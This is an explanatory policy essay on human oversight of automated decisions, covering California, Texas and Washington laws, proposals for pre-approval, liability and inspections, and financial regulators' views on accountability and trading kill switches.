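Simple review is the easiest form of oversight to game. Kentucky's law doesn't always require even that, because whether a review is needed depends on the risk and the use. Khan also describes bills that exempt a company from disclosing that it used AI in a document, such as a health care letter, if the document gets any human review. A company could then have someone glance at each letter and not tell patients that it used AI.

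**Protected authority.** SB 1011 would give workers at electricity and gas companies "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. According to a California Legislature analysis, an April 2026 version required reviewers to have relevant expertise, enough time and data to evaluate the output, and the power to reject it without adverse consequences for themselves. Khan reports that an earlier version also prohibited workflows and performance metrics that might pressure workers to accept the model's recommendations.

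An inspector can check whether employees who often override the system get worse appraisals, though a small office won't provide much data. The inspector can also measure how long an override takes. If officials have to write a page of reasons to disagree but need only one click to agree, a law could require the same page for a random sample of agreements. Agreeing would then save less time on average, and inspectors would have written reasons for some of the decisions where officials followed the system, but officials would have less time for other cases.

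A limit on average caseloads is easier to verify than the quality of officials' attention, and more flexible than a minimum time per file. An official who reviews 40 files in an eight-hour day has an average of 12 minutes for each, but can spend less on simple files and more on complicated ones. The drawback is the cost of extra staff. An agency that refuses 1,000 claims a day would need 25 officials at 40 files each, compared with five at 200. It could get around the limit by counting a family's four claims as one file or by giving the officials other work, so the law would have to define a file and count only the hours spent on review. Even then, a limit wouldn't ensure that officials use the extra time well.

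**Independent evidence.** California weakened the review requirement in SB 947 before passing it. From July 2027, an employer that relies "primarily" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee must have a person corroborate the decision. An earlier version required employers to have the reviewer conduct "an independent investigation", according to an analysis from the California Legislature. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) says the final law lets the reviewer use either the information underlying the output or other supporting information, such as personnel records and witness interviews. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* made the law sound stricter than it is by reporting that managers must back up such decisions with other evidence.

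Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a worker for scanning too few packages. The manager opens the scanner data, confirms the low number and signs the dismissal. But the scanner had been broken for two weeks, so the manager checked the recommendation against the same faulty data that produced it. A repair record or a conversation with the worker would have revealed the mistake.

The law has other weak points. An employer can argue that it relied on the software only partly. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed workers' right to sue. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so if the state caught one violation in ten, an employer would pay an average of $50 per violation, which may be less than the cost of an hour of a manager's time. But prosecutors can also seek other relief.

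Still, the final law contains a useful safeguard. The employer has to tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system, and the employee can ask for a description of the data it used about them. The warehouse worker knows about the broken scanner and has good reason to mention it. This may catch more errors than a manager's second look, but only after the worker has lost the job.

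Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, which would also have covered hiring and promotion, partly because it imposed notice requirements on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", HR Dive reported. Business groups still objected to the narrower bill. The California Chamber of Commerce complained of broad definitions and undefined standards, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). But the phrase "an independent investigation" was arguably clearer than the wording that replaced it.

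A law could require reviewers to record their own decision before they see the system's. Green cites experiments in which this improved decisions. The benefit may be small, however, because radiologists in one experiment followed wrong advice almost as often when they saw it after making their own reading as when they saw it before. The stronger reason for the requirement is that it creates a record of when reviewers change their minds. If an official's first judgment is right in 90% of cases but they abandon it whenever the system disagrees, auditors could see that in the log.

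An official in a hurry could enter "refuse" as the first judgment every time and then copy the system's answer. An inspector would notice a column of identical first judgments, but might not notice one filled in at random. The requirement also uses up most of the time that AI was supposed to save, because officials have to decide every case without help. If an agency handles 1,000 files a day and each takes ten minutes, deciding all of them first takes about 167 hours of staff time a day. Doing this for a random 10% would take about 17 hours and still show how much officials defer to the system.

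### Banning the automated decision

Some laws prohibit AI from making the decision instead of trying to improve the review. Texas's SB 815 bans using algorithms to deny health care benefits, according to Khan, while a 2026 Washington law lets an algorithm propose a denial but requires a physician to review it.

Washington's approach is easier to satisfy on paper. A doctor who signs 50 denials at a time has arguably reviewed them all, as in the dispute over Cigna. To enforce the law against such a doctor, the state would have to show that the reviews were inadequate. In Texas, an inspector can first check whether an algorithm helped produce the denial at all, which is simpler to establish. The insurer's software and records should provide much of the answer.

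An algorithm can still influence denials even if the law bans it from making them. An insurer might let software approve the straightforward claims and send the rest to doctors. The doctors would know that the software hadn't approved these claims, and might treat that as a recommendation to refuse them. Whether this counts as using an algorithm to deny a claim would depend on the statute's wording and how the regulator applies it. The insurer could reduce the problem by mixing in some claims that the software would have approved, which would also reveal how often the doctors refuse valid claims.

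A ban also means losing whatever the system does well. If an algorithm is more accurate than the insurer's doctors, banning it will lead to more wrongful denials. Reviewing every claim by hand also takes longer and costs more, which may raise members' premiums. A ban therefore makes most sense where a wrongful denial does serious harm and the regulator has no good way to test the algorithm or its reviewers. A ban that applies only to denials should also be easier to defend, because insurers can still use AI to pay valid claims faster.

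### Approving the system before anyone uses it

Green would make agencies prove that human oversight works before they rely on it. Under this proposal, which Green calls institutional oversight, an agency would have to justify both the algorithm and the human review in writing, then get public approval before using them.

The agency would first ask whether it should use the algorithm at all. Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, would be banned. For the rest, the answer would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

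| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm makes most or all of the decisions | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

Checking whether a housing application is complete takes little discretion, so a well-tested algorithm could do it with light supervision. Deciding whether a tenant had a good reason for leaving her last home takes much more discretion, so people should decide, and the agency would have to show that the algorithm helped them do so.

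To show this, the agency would test people and the algorithm together, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with its own staff. It would also have to keep monitoring the results after launch. Green would assume that oversight doesn't work until the agency shows otherwise. When Green wrote in 2022, no policy in the survey required such a test before launch.

For the second stage, Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use and get the city council's approval at a public meeting. State and federal agencies could instead publish their plans, invite comments and respond to them, as they already do for new regulations.

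This design moves responsibility from the official who signs the refusals to the managers who chose the system. It also lets the public reject a system that would be harmful even if it made no errors, such as an accurate tool for mass surveillance. A reviewer who checks one case at a time cannot reject the whole system.

An agency could still game the process by testing its most careful staff, giving them more time than they will have at work, or planting obvious errors. It could also write a report so long and technical that the council approves it unread. Independent testers and a short public summary would help. The main drawback is delay, which matters if the current method is worse than the proposed one. A small town may also be unable to afford the experiments, but towns that use the same software under similar working conditions could share results.

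Green's proposal covers government. A city council couldn't sensibly vote on every employer's hiring software, but a law could make private companies test their reviewers and give the results to a regulator before launch.

### Making the company pay for wrong decisions

A law could also make the company pay for wrong decisions, however it conducts its reviews. The company would then have a reason to find the combination of software and people that makes the fewest expensive mistakes, and complying only on paper wouldn't reduce what it owed.

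Liability is a weaker deterrent because most people harmed by a wrong decision never make a claim. If a wrongful refusal costs an applicant $10,000 and one in 20 victims wins compensation, the company expects to pay $500 per mistake and has no financial reason to spend $600 preventing one. To bear the full cost, it would have to pay each successful claimant $200,000. The company can also reduce its expected costs by making refusals harder to understand or appeals slower. And since people rarely sue over benefits they should not have received, liability could push an agency to approve too many applications.

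Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, applies similar reasoning to contracts between companies. A provider could back its promise of effective oversight by agreeing to pay a client if the system fails. If the client can prove only half of the failures, the provider has to promise at least twice the loss for the payments to cover the client's losses on average. Courts may treat a payment that large as a penalty and refuse to enforce it. In Bauer's model, this refusal can perpetuate itself. Without enforceable promises, good providers can't distinguish themselves from bad ones, so courts see no market for real oversight that enforcement would protect.

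Bauer used the proof checker Lean to verify that the core of the argument follows from its assumptions. The assumptions are harder to accept. The model requires courts to recognize a provider's ability to maintain human oversight as an interest worth protecting, and Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no court that has done so. Bauer also chose the model's numbers from legal sources instead of estimating them from data. The model covers penalties that companies agree on privately, so it doesn't show a legislature how large a regulator's fine should be. The simpler point that payments must rise as proof becomes harder doesn't depend on any of this.

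### Inspecting the decisions

Regulators can look for errors that nobody reports. SB 1011 would have California's utilities regulator set standards for AI, receive companies' compliance plans and, in some cases, prohibit a model, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1011 (McNerney)* (2026). A company may fear a ban on using a system more than a $500 penalty. But a compliance plan is another document that a company can write well and then ignore.

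A stronger power would let inspectors arrive unannounced, choose files at random and work out the right answers themselves. Suppose an inspector takes 300 decisions from the housing agency and finds that the AI system got 15 wrong and 12 were still wrong after review. Across all 300 files, the officials reduced errors by only three, which could easily be luck. If a larger sample showed the same pattern, the agency would have to explain what its officials were doing.

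This uses real errors rather than seeded ones, so reviewers can't learn to recognize them. At half an hour per file, one inspector would need nearly four weeks to check 300 files. Before an inspection, the agency could add reasons to its files that nobody wrote at the time, so inspectors would need access to the original time-stamped records. Inspectors also have to use their powers. Among the same 32 companies, New York City's department found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17.

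### Accountability without a person in the loop

Some financial regulators doubt that laws should depend on a person in the loop. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, thought retaining overall accountability was more important. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said that relying on a person in the loop for everything an AI agent does was "unlikely to be realistic", according to CNA's *Agentic AI may require regulatory reform, BOE’s Breeden says*.

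Breeden was concerned about agents that trade or make payments faster than people can follow. If many trading agents react to the same news in the same way, they could deepen a market crash even if each trade looks sensible. A person approving every trade would be too slow and would miss their combined effect. The Bank of England is therefore considering "kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across the whole market, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

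Several banks and insurers made a related argument at meetings the Bank of England held in late 2025. They wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring what AI systems do, according to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026). The firms would save money if they needed fewer reviewers, but research on automation bias supports them on the narrower point that a reviewer's presence doesn't show that a system is safe.

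Firms can also comply with overall accountability only on paper. A senior manager responsible for an AI system can collect policies, certificates and reassuring reports, and later argue that they took reasonable care. To make that responsibility meaningful, a regulator has to measure results and act on them. In January 2026, British MPs criticized the Bank and its fellow regulator for a "wait-and-see approach" to AI in finance. The argument also fits some decisions better than others, because a kill switch can stop a market crash but doesn't help someone wrongly refused a loan.

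Hardoon (2026), in *The ‘human exception’ in AI governance*, argues that people and AI systems should face the same measurable tests. Hardoon, a former chief data officer of Singapore's financial regulator, points out that a company may keep full transcripts of an AI agent's calls and monitor them continuously, but check only a sample of its human operators' calls. The company may then never find out if tired operators make more mistakes than the AI.

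This principle is sound when the goal is accuracy. A housing agency could give the same 500 claims to its AI system, to officials working alone and to officials using the system, then compare their errors. If the officials made the system's decisions worse, the agency would have good reason to give them a different job.

Hardoon would go further and monitor reviewers for fatigue in real time, but concedes that employees and unions would resist. They would have good reason, since reviewers who feel constantly watched may take fewer risks and stop overriding the system. Testing the whole office with seeded errors would give much of the same information with less surveillance. Neither method can show whether an applicant had a chance to explain her circumstances to someone who listened, so a law meant to guarantee this has to require it separately.
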